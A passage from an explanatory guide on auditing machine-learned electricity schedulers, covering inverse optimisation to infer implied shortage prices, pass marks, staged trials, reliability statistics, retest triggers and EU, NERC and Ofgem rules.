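| 30 MW | 1% | C off | At most $6,767/MWh |
| 30 MW | 5% | C ready | At least $1,433/MWh |
| 20 MW | 4% | C off | At most $2,600/MWh |
| 40 MW | 2.5% | C ready | At least $2,100/MWh |

Any price from $2,100 to $2,600/MWh is consistent with all four decisions. More cases of the same kind would narrow this range only if their break-even prices fell inside it. If the scheduler readied C for a 30 MW shortfall that was sure to happen, for example, the auditor could infer only that the price is at least $167/MWh, which is already known.

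### When no weights fit exactly

Suppose the scheduler also leaves C off when there is an 8% chance of a 25 MW shortfall. That decision implies a price of at most $1,100/MWh, so no single price now explains the whole record. The auditor has to choose the price that fits best, and that price depends on how the method measures error.

A price between $2,100 and $2,600/MWh still explains four of the five decisions. Another method chooses the price that minimizes the total extra cost of the decisions over their best alternatives. This gives $1,433/MWh, with a total extra cost of $1,333. That price explains only three of the five decisions, but the total extra cost is lower than at $2,100 to $2,600/MWh. A single odd decision has lowered the estimate by at least 30%.

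Chan and colleagues' survey describes a similar choice for general problems. Measuring the distance between the observed plan and the best plan gives estimates that, under certain conditions, approach the best possible fit as data accumulate, but the calculation is hard. Measuring excess cost is much easier but lacks that guarantee. Chan and colleagues also warn that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the estimated weights.

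If a scheduler makes random choices, the auditor can run it many times on the same input. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* deals with such repeated observations, where several noisy records share one underlying best decision.

Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, propose a measure of fit for linear problems that resembles $R^2$ in statistics. It compares the error of the best weights with the average error over a set of candidates, one for each limit in the problem:

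$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{error with the best-fitting weights}}{\text{average error over the candidates}}.$$

$\rho$ equals 1 when some weights explain the plan exactly. In the example, when demand is 150 MW and C is off, A can produce anywhere from 90 to 100 MW and B supplies the rest. If A produces 100 MW, the plan is exactly what a scheduler that treats A as cheaper would choose, so $\rho$ is 1. At 99 MW, the distance to the nearer end of the range is 1 MW and the average distance to the two ends is 5 MW, so $\rho$ is 0.8. At 95 MW, $\rho$ is 0, and we can't tell from the plan which generator the scheduler treats as cheaper.

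The plan of 95 MW is exactly optimal only if the weights make the two generators equally expensive or give cost no weight. If all the weights are zero, every plan is optimal, so the method has to exclude that case by fixing the total size of the weights. Like $R^2$, the measure never falls when the auditor allows more terms in the objective, so a high value is weak evidence when the objective has dozens of adjustable weights.

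### Recovering generators' costs

Researchers have tested inverse optimisation in electricity mostly on markets. *A data-driven merit order* (2025) explains that in energy modelling the term usually means recovering market data from market outcomes. In *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, Liang and Dvorkin (2023) inferred the confidential prices at which generators offer to sell. Their method relies on the local price of electricity, which American market operators publish for each point on the network. A generator running between its minimum and maximum output is marginal, meaning it would supply the next megawatt at its location. In a simple model without ramp limits, its offer must equal the local price. For a generator at full output, the local price gives only an upper limit on its offer.

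The simulation covered 2,136 hours of the New York market, using a network with 1,814 nodes and 362 generators. Each generator divided its output into ten blocks with separate prices. The method recovered 44% of the block prices, with an average error of 0.88%. More than four-fifths of those prices came from fewer than five hours of data each, and 53 generators were never marginal, so the method could learn nothing about their offers.

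Liang and Dvorkin then simulated the market with a fuller model that included ramp limits, but still left those limits out of the inverse calculation. The share of prices recovered fell to 36% and the average error rose to 3.47%. The errors stayed small because a generator free to change its output had rarely reached its ramp limit. Mistakes in the published prices could cause larger errors. On a 14-node network, large errors in 5% of the prices shifted one generator's estimate by 14.64% when the method averaged the data. A version that worked like a median was off by only 0.45%.

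An auditor of a learned scheduler usually has less data, because the scheduler produces a plan but no local prices. In *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) inferred costs from schedules and demand alone. Their simulated network had 24 nodes and 12 generators, each with an unknown running cost between €10 and €50/MWh and an unknown start-up cost between €500 and €10,000. Generators and lines failed at random, and each generator's bid differed from its true running cost by a random amount, typically €2.50/MWh.

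The Bayesian method returns a range of plausible costs instead of a single best estimate. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(\theta\mid x)\propto p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta),$$

so the probability of the costs $\theta$ after observing the schedule $x$ depends on how plausible they were beforehand and how likely they are to produce that schedule. Pirlet and colleagues could not calculate the second term directly. They drew costs at random, solved unit commitment for each draw, and trained a neural network on about 262,000 of these simulated days to estimate the probabilities.

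From a single day's schedule, the network narrowed the running costs to small ranges around the true values, but the ranges for start-up costs stayed almost as wide as the original €500 to €10,000. The three-generator example shows why. If a 30 MW shortfall is certain and unserved energy costs $10,000/MWh, readying C is worthwhile at any cost up to $297,000, so the decision to ready it reveals almost nothing about the actual cost. Pirlet and colleagues suggest that several days of schedules might reveal more.

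Pirlet and colleagues also ran an inverse optimisation that assumed no failures and no random bidding. Its cost estimates were further from the true values than the Bayesian method's, and often fell where the Bayesian method gave a low probability. When a random failure forced an expensive generator to run, the inverse optimisation could fit the plan only by treating that generator as cheaper. The comparison favours the Bayesian method, which had the correct model of the random events. Even so, its ranges were slightly too narrow, and Pirlet and colleagues caution that such overconfidence would be a problem in safety-critical use.

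### Applying the method to a learned scheduler

None of these studies infers the weights of a learned scheduler, and neither does related work on factories and controllers. *Production Scheduling Identification* (2026) estimates an industrial plant's parameters from electricity prices and meter readings. Power research uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from sequences of decisions, mainly to build agents. van der Sar and colleagues class it as a form of imitation learning, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (2022) proposes using it to copy expert dispatchers without writing a reward by hand.

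The closest case to a learned scheduler is *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026), which studies a simulated generator controller that responds to measurements of valve position, mechanical power and frequency. Given an exact estimate of that response, its methods found an objective that reproduced it to numerical precision. Finding the objective of a network that schedules dozens of generators is a much harder problem. Studies of learned schedulers may exist, but auditors don't yet have an established error rate for using these methods on them.

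Liang and Dvorkin were observing a market, so they had to wait for a generator to become marginal, but an auditor can construct inputs that make a scheduler's decision close. If a few decisions have narrowed the shortage price to between $2,100 and $2,600/MWh, the auditor should next test a decision that breaks even at a price near $2,350/MWh. Each such test halves the range, so five would narrow it to about $16/MWh if the scheduler behaves consistently.

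### Several objectives can explain the same plans

Some differences between objectives would be undetectable even with unlimited tests. The tests reveal only the ratios between weights, so the auditor needs one known cost to express the weights in dollars. The reference is usually fuel, in which case the dollar figures are only as reliable as the scheduler's response to fuel costs. Adding a potential-based shaping term to a reinforcement-learning agent's reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so two quite different reward functions can lead to identical decisions in every situation.

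A limit missing from the auditor's model can look like a preference. Suppose the scheduler runs A at 95 MW and B at 55 MW when demand is 150 MW. An auditor using inverse optimisation would conclude that the scheduler treats the $20 and $50 generators as equally expensive. But if the operator requires 10 MW of fast reserve and each generator can raise its output by only 5 MW in time, this is the only split that complies, and the scheduler may be minimising cost perfectly. Before interpreting any weight, the auditor should compare the model with the list of limits, including those that repair rules enforce.

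The scheduler may also have no single objective. A neural network can act on one shortage price in winter and another in summer, or follow something like the 5% rule, and inverse optimisation will still return a best-fitting set of weights. The auditor can test those weights by estimating them on half of the cases and using them to predict the decisions in the other half. The test should include plenty of close decisions, because almost any price predicts the easy ones. If the predictions fail, a table of implied prices by season, demand level and size of shortfall describes the scheduler better than one average. The designer can then investigate specific patterns in the table, such as a price that ranges from $1,100 to $40,100/MWh with the size of the shortfall.

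## Deciding whether to accept the scheduler and when to test it again

An audit produces passes, failures and estimates, and someone has to use them to decide whether the scheduler may run part of a grid. People who have paid for a system and already seen its results can easily find reasons why a failure doesn't matter. The operator can guard against this by setting the pass marks before the tests and handing over control in stages.

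### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark should reflect what the operator can tolerate, not what the scheduler happens to achieve. Suppose the operator of the three-generator system prices unserved energy at $10,000/MWh and will accept an expected loss of up to $1,000 from any one wrong decision about C. If the scheduler acts on a different price $\lambda'$, its most expensive mistakes come when it is almost indifferent about readying C. The expected loss from the wrong choice is then

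$$2{,}000\,\left|\frac{10{,}000-100}{\lambda'-100}-1\right|.$$

The scheduler passes if $\lambda'$ lies between $6,700 and $19,900/MWh, because its worst mistake then costs no more than $1,000. A tolerance of 20% either way would be simpler, but it would reject a scheduler that acts on $15,000/MWh, whose worst mistake costs only $671.

Some pass marks allow no tolerance. For example, a plan that breaks a generator's minimum running time is unusable however cheap it is, so the operator shouldn't combine the tests into one score that lets savings offset broken limits.

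A pass is weaker evidence when the developer can make repeated attempts. If a poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The auditor should use new test cases for each submission and record every attempt, including the failures.

Before testing, the operator also has to name who may accept each kind of failure, and that person shouldn't be on the team that built the scheduler. The head of the control room might accept a slightly expensive plan, but if a regulator has set a limit on the cuts any district may suffer, only the regulator can waive it. Each acceptance needs a reason, an expiry date and a measure that limits the harm in the meantime. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) recommends independent challenge of this kind, and leaves each organisation to decide whether it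 can tolerate the uncertainty left after testing.

### The audit record

The record starts by identifying exactly what the auditor tested:

- the written objective, with every price, limit and fairness rule
- the training reward, with its scaling, clipping, shaping terms and discount factor
- the training data, with their dates and the weeks set aside for testing
- the repair steps, and the solver's version and tolerance
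- the model version, with a checksum of its trained parameters, because two training runs of the same code can produce different schedulers

The tests follow. The results below are invented, for a scheduler that runs the three-generator system.

| Test | Question answered | Pass mark | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit checks on held-out days | Do the plans keep every limit? | No breach in 1,000 days | No breach | Accept |
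| Worst-case proof | How short can C's output leave customers? | At most 5 MW for demand of 150–190 MW | At most 1.2 MW | Accept; operators take over outside this range |
| Single outages | Can the plan withstand a failure? | No line above its rating | 20 MW overload if a line to the South fails | Reject; require 20 MW of generation in the South |
| Exact optimum with the same forecasts | How much does the plan waste? | Penalised cost within 2% | 1.4% above | Accept |
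| Merit-order rule | Is the scheduler better than a simple rule? | Lower penalised cost and higher training reward | Better on both | Accept |
| Count of repairs | Does the model or the repair code decide? | Repair changes under 1% of decisions | 0.6% | Accept |
| District swap | Does a district's name affect its cuts? | Totals differ by at most 1 MWh | 7.2 MWh | Reject; remove the names and retrain |
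| Implied shortage price | Does it act on the stated price? | $6,700–19,900/MWh | $8,000–8,600/MWh | Accept |
| Stress scenarios | Does it prepare for rare events? | No avoidable power cut in 300 unseen cases | Two, both late in a cold spell | Operators plan cold spells; control room head accepts this until 31 March |

This scheduler can't take control yet. The developer must retrain it to remove the district names, and because retraining creates a new model version, must then repeat every test, not only the one that failed. The old version can still run beside the operators in the meantime, because nobody acts on its plans.

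### From replay to limited authority

Replaying past days is the quickest stage. At the 0.12 seconds per case that Pramita and O'Sullivan measured for their policy and its dispatch, ten years of daily plans would take about seven minutes. The auditor can use replay to check whether the scheduler keeps the limits and how its costs compare with those of the operators' plans. The auditor has to supply the forecasts available at the time, because later corrections would give the scheduler information that the operators didn't have. Old records also predate changes to the grid, so demand data from 2016 can't be used to test how a scheduler would manage batteries built since then.

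In the next stage, the scheduler receives live data and produces plans on time, but the operators keep control. This tests how it handles problems that replay usually hides, such as missing meter readings, late forecasts, and a unit that breaks down while the scheduler is calculating. If the operators don't see the scheduler's plans, their decisions remain a fair comparison. Engineers can later review the largest differences between the two sets of plans without knowing which came from the scheduler.

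Because nobody carries out the scheduler's plans, this stage can't directly show what they would have led to. Suppose the scheduler would have emptied a battery on Monday evening, but the operators kept it full. If Tuesday's calculation starts from the real battery, the test leaves out the effects of the scheduler's Monday decision. If it starts from a simulated empty battery, the result depends on the simulator. An auditor can run both versions, using the real starting point to test each decision and the simulated one to check whether mistakes build up.

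A short trial can even favour the wrong scheduler. Suppose demand in the three-generator system has a 1% chance of reaching the 190 MW peak during one hour each evening. Over 90 evenings, a scheduler that always leaves C off avoids $180,000 in readying costs, and there is a 40% chance that no peak occurs. If none does, the scheduler would score well on cost alone despite ignoring the risk.

Giving the scheduler limited authority exposes it to the effects of its own decisions. The operator might let it control one battery, or a few generators within fixed output ranges, while the rest of the system keeps enough reserve to cover the scheduler's worst mistake. This stage shows how the physical equipment responds and whether operators notice errors in time. It can also show whether other people change their behaviour, for example if battery traders learn to predict the scheduler and adjust their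 offers.

The scheduler needs a fallback plan that still works at the moment of handover. If the scheduler has left C unready and fails at the start of the peak hour, it is too late for a fallback that relies on C. Before each commitment deadline, the system has to check that a safe plan exists from the current state of every generator and battery. An exact solver could produce a safe plan for the day ahead, but it may not finish in time, so the operator also needs a simple rule or stored plan that can be used immediately. Operators should practise the handover, because they may lose the skill of planning by hand if the scheduler normally does it. Ofgem lists loss of skills among the unintended consequences that users should consider.

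### What a clean trial can prove

Before the trial, the operator has to define a bad day, for instance one on which customers lose power that a feasible plan could have supplied. Under this definition, cuts that a storm makes unavoidable don't count against the scheduler. Let $p$ be the daily chance of a bad day. If the days are independent, the earlier formula for replay tests also applies to a trial, and after $n$ days without a bad one the 95% upper bound on $p$ is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$.

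| Length of trial with no bad day | Upper bound on the daily rate | Bad days that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.3% | 12 a year |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 0.08% | 3 in ten years |
| 30 years | 0.03% | 1 in ten years |

Showing that a scheduler has fewer than one bad day in ten years therefore takes a trial of about 30 years with no bad days. A single bad day during the trial raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7 and the time needed to 47 years. Even a scheduler twice as reliable as required, with one bad day in 20 years, has only a 22% chance of completing the 30 years without one.

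A shorter trial is still worth running, because it catches schedulers that fail often. A scheduler that averages one bad day a month would almost certainly have one within a year, while a scheduler that averages one a year would have a 37% chance of having none in that time.

Ten regions running the scheduler for three years provide 30 region-years, but these count as 30 independent years only if the regions fail separately. Copies of one model share the same mistakes, and a large storm can reach several regions at once. If the developer also retrains and replaces the model every three months, no version builds up more than about 90 days of evidence, and the auditor has to justify carrying over results from earlier versions.

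Claims about rare events must therefore rest on stress tests and proof as well. If stress days make up a share $\pi$ of all days, then

$$p=\pi\,q_{\text{stress}}+(1-\pi)\,q_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where each $q$ is the chance of failure on that kind of day. Suppose severe cold comes once in 1,000 days, and the scheduler handles 300 independent cold scenarios without a failure. The upper bound on $q_{\text{stress}}$ is 1%, so cold days add at most one bad day in 100,000, or about one in 274 years.

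Ordinary days then become the main difficulty. To show that the total is below one bad day in ten years, the auditor needs about 11,400 clean simulated days of ordinary weather. Two 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. Raising each to 97.5% restores 95% for the pair and increases the number of ordinary days to about 14,100. A computer can simulate that many quickly, but the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the estimate of $\pi$. If severe cold comes ten times as often as assumed, its contribution to the total is ten times as large. Three hundred small variations of one storm also don't count as 300 independent scenarios.

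A proof can replace this sampling for the limits and input range it covers, even for rare days. The auditor still has to test everything else.

### When to test again

An acceptance applies to one model on one grid. The operator should list in advance the changes that end it:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, even with the same code | Every result that depends on the trained parameters | All |
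| New repair rules, forecaster or solver settings | The final plans, even if the model is the same | Limit checks, cost comparison, count of repairs, implied price |
| A new or retired line, generator or battery | Flows, reserves and the set of possible failures | Limit checks, outages, stress scenarios, proof |
| A new large load | The range of demand in the tests | All tests that fix a demand range |
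| A changed tariff | The times at which customers use power | Replay with new demand patterns, trade-offs, cuts by district |
| A changed shortage price or fairness rule | The objective itself | Retrain if necessary, then all |

A 20 MW data centre that runs around the clock would raise ordinary demand in the three-generator system from 150 to 170 MW. A and B together can supply only 160 MW, so C, previously a precaution, would be needed every day. Peak demand would rise to 210 MW, which is outside the verified range and 10 MW more than all three generators can supply.

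A tariff can have a similar effect without increasing total demand. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, thousands of electric cars may start charging together, and a scheduler trained on staggered charging will predict a much slower rise in demand.

Changing a price in the objective also raises the question of who has the authority to do it. Owens, who founded the energy platform AIxEnergy, asks in an opinion article who gets to update the values in a grid system's objectives. He gives the example of a model for restoring power that maximises economic output and so reconnects warehouses before nursing homes. The audit record can settle the practical part of the question by naming who may change each price and who must approve the change.

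If operators start overriding the plan more often, they may have noticed a problem that testing hasn't yet revealed. Suppose they normally override 5% of daily plans. In a month of 30 plans, five or more overrides would occur by chance about once in 64 months, so five is a reasonable trigger for a new audit. But if the true rate doubled to 10%, only 18% of months would reach that number. A running total over several months is better at detecting a slow increase. Reviewers should also read the reasons for the overrides, because if one broken sensor caused ten of them, the sensor needs to be repaired and a new audit is unnecessary.

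Overrides may fall because the scheduler has improved or because staff have stopped checking its plans. Ofgem warns about overconfidence as well as distrust where human oversight serves as a safeguard. An operator can test for overconfidence by inserting a few deliberately faulty plans in a training simulator and counting how many the staff catch. A full audit at fixed intervals, perhaps yearly, covers gradual changes that never trigger a retest.

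### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 113 postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as these electricity safety components, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

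It remains unsettled whether a learned scheduler is a safety component. Under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The recital excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. A scheduler that only minimises fuel cost fits that exclusion, but one whose objective also limits unserved energy or keeps voltage within safe bounds could be argued to have a safety function, because its purpose isn't solely optimisation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

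Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same scheduler could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* mostly suggest that schedulers are not high-risk. An imbalance forecast is not high-risk, even if an error could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, because the link to harm is indirect. Demand forecasting for grid optimisation is not high-risk either. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator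 checks is not. None of the electricity examples covers a system that commits or dispatches generators.

On this reading, an ordinary day-ahead scheduler with separate security checks is probably not high-risk. The case for classifying a scheduler as high-risk is much stronger if it chooses emergency power cuts, or if no other system would stop it from overloading a line. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider that decides its scheduler is not high-risk should write down why, including what would happen if the scheduler failed.

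For a high-risk scheduler, the Act comes closer than the North American or British rules to requiring evidence about objectives. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, much like the pass marks above. Annex IV requires technical documentation of what the system is designed to optimise for. This covers the written objective but not the implied one, so a provider could comply without working out the shortage price on which the scheduler acts. Article 14 requires human oversight. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and Article 27 exempts these systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment that many other high-risk systems need. Even a high-risk scheduler could therefore be used in a control room without an outside check of who bears its cuts.

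Under recital 9 of the amending regulation, the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, where strictly necessary, also covers systems that are not high-risk. Subject to strict safeguards, a company could rely on this to check whether its scheduler cuts off households with disabled residents more often than other households.

The law requires a new review after fewer kinds of change than are listed above. According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining may not count as a significant design change, even though it can alter every plan the scheduler produces.

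### North American and British rules

NERC, the North American reliability body, regulates what operators must achieve, largely regardless of the software they use. Its standard TOP-002 requires whoever balances supply and demand to have a next-day plan for generator commitment, dispatch and reserves. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that the grid's real-time condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes, and PER-003 requires certified staff in control rooms. NERC's cyber-security standards also control changes to important software, but they don't cover what a model optimises.

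These standards are mandatory, while NERC's white papers and guidelines, including its work on machine learning in real-time operations, are advisory. A scheduler that valued unserved energy at a tenth of the stated price could satisfy the standards as long as its plans met the reserve and security requirements. The standards require evidence about plans and human responsibility, but not about the scheduler's objective.

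Britain relies on its existing energy regulations. Ofgem describes its AI guidance, updated in May 2026, as good practice that supplements licence conditions, such as the duty to treat customers fairly. The guidance covers AI that controls batteries. It recommends change control, record-keeping, testing, human oversight and monitoring for drift. A company can monitor drift by comparing the AI with an independent system, such as a conventional program or a simulated copy of the equipment.

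The guidance comes closest to addressing evidence about objectives in its discussion of black boxes, where it lists "what decisions the AI would have made under different scenarios" among the factors that can make a system transparent. A counterfactual test measures this. But the guidance's practices on governance, risk and competence don't include comparing the training reward with the written objective or estimating the weights on which a system acts.

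An operator who wants such evidence can require it in the purchase contract. The contract should give the auditor access to the reward code and to the scheduler's proposals before repair, along with the right to run the scheduler on new inputs. It should also require the supplier to give notice before each retraining.
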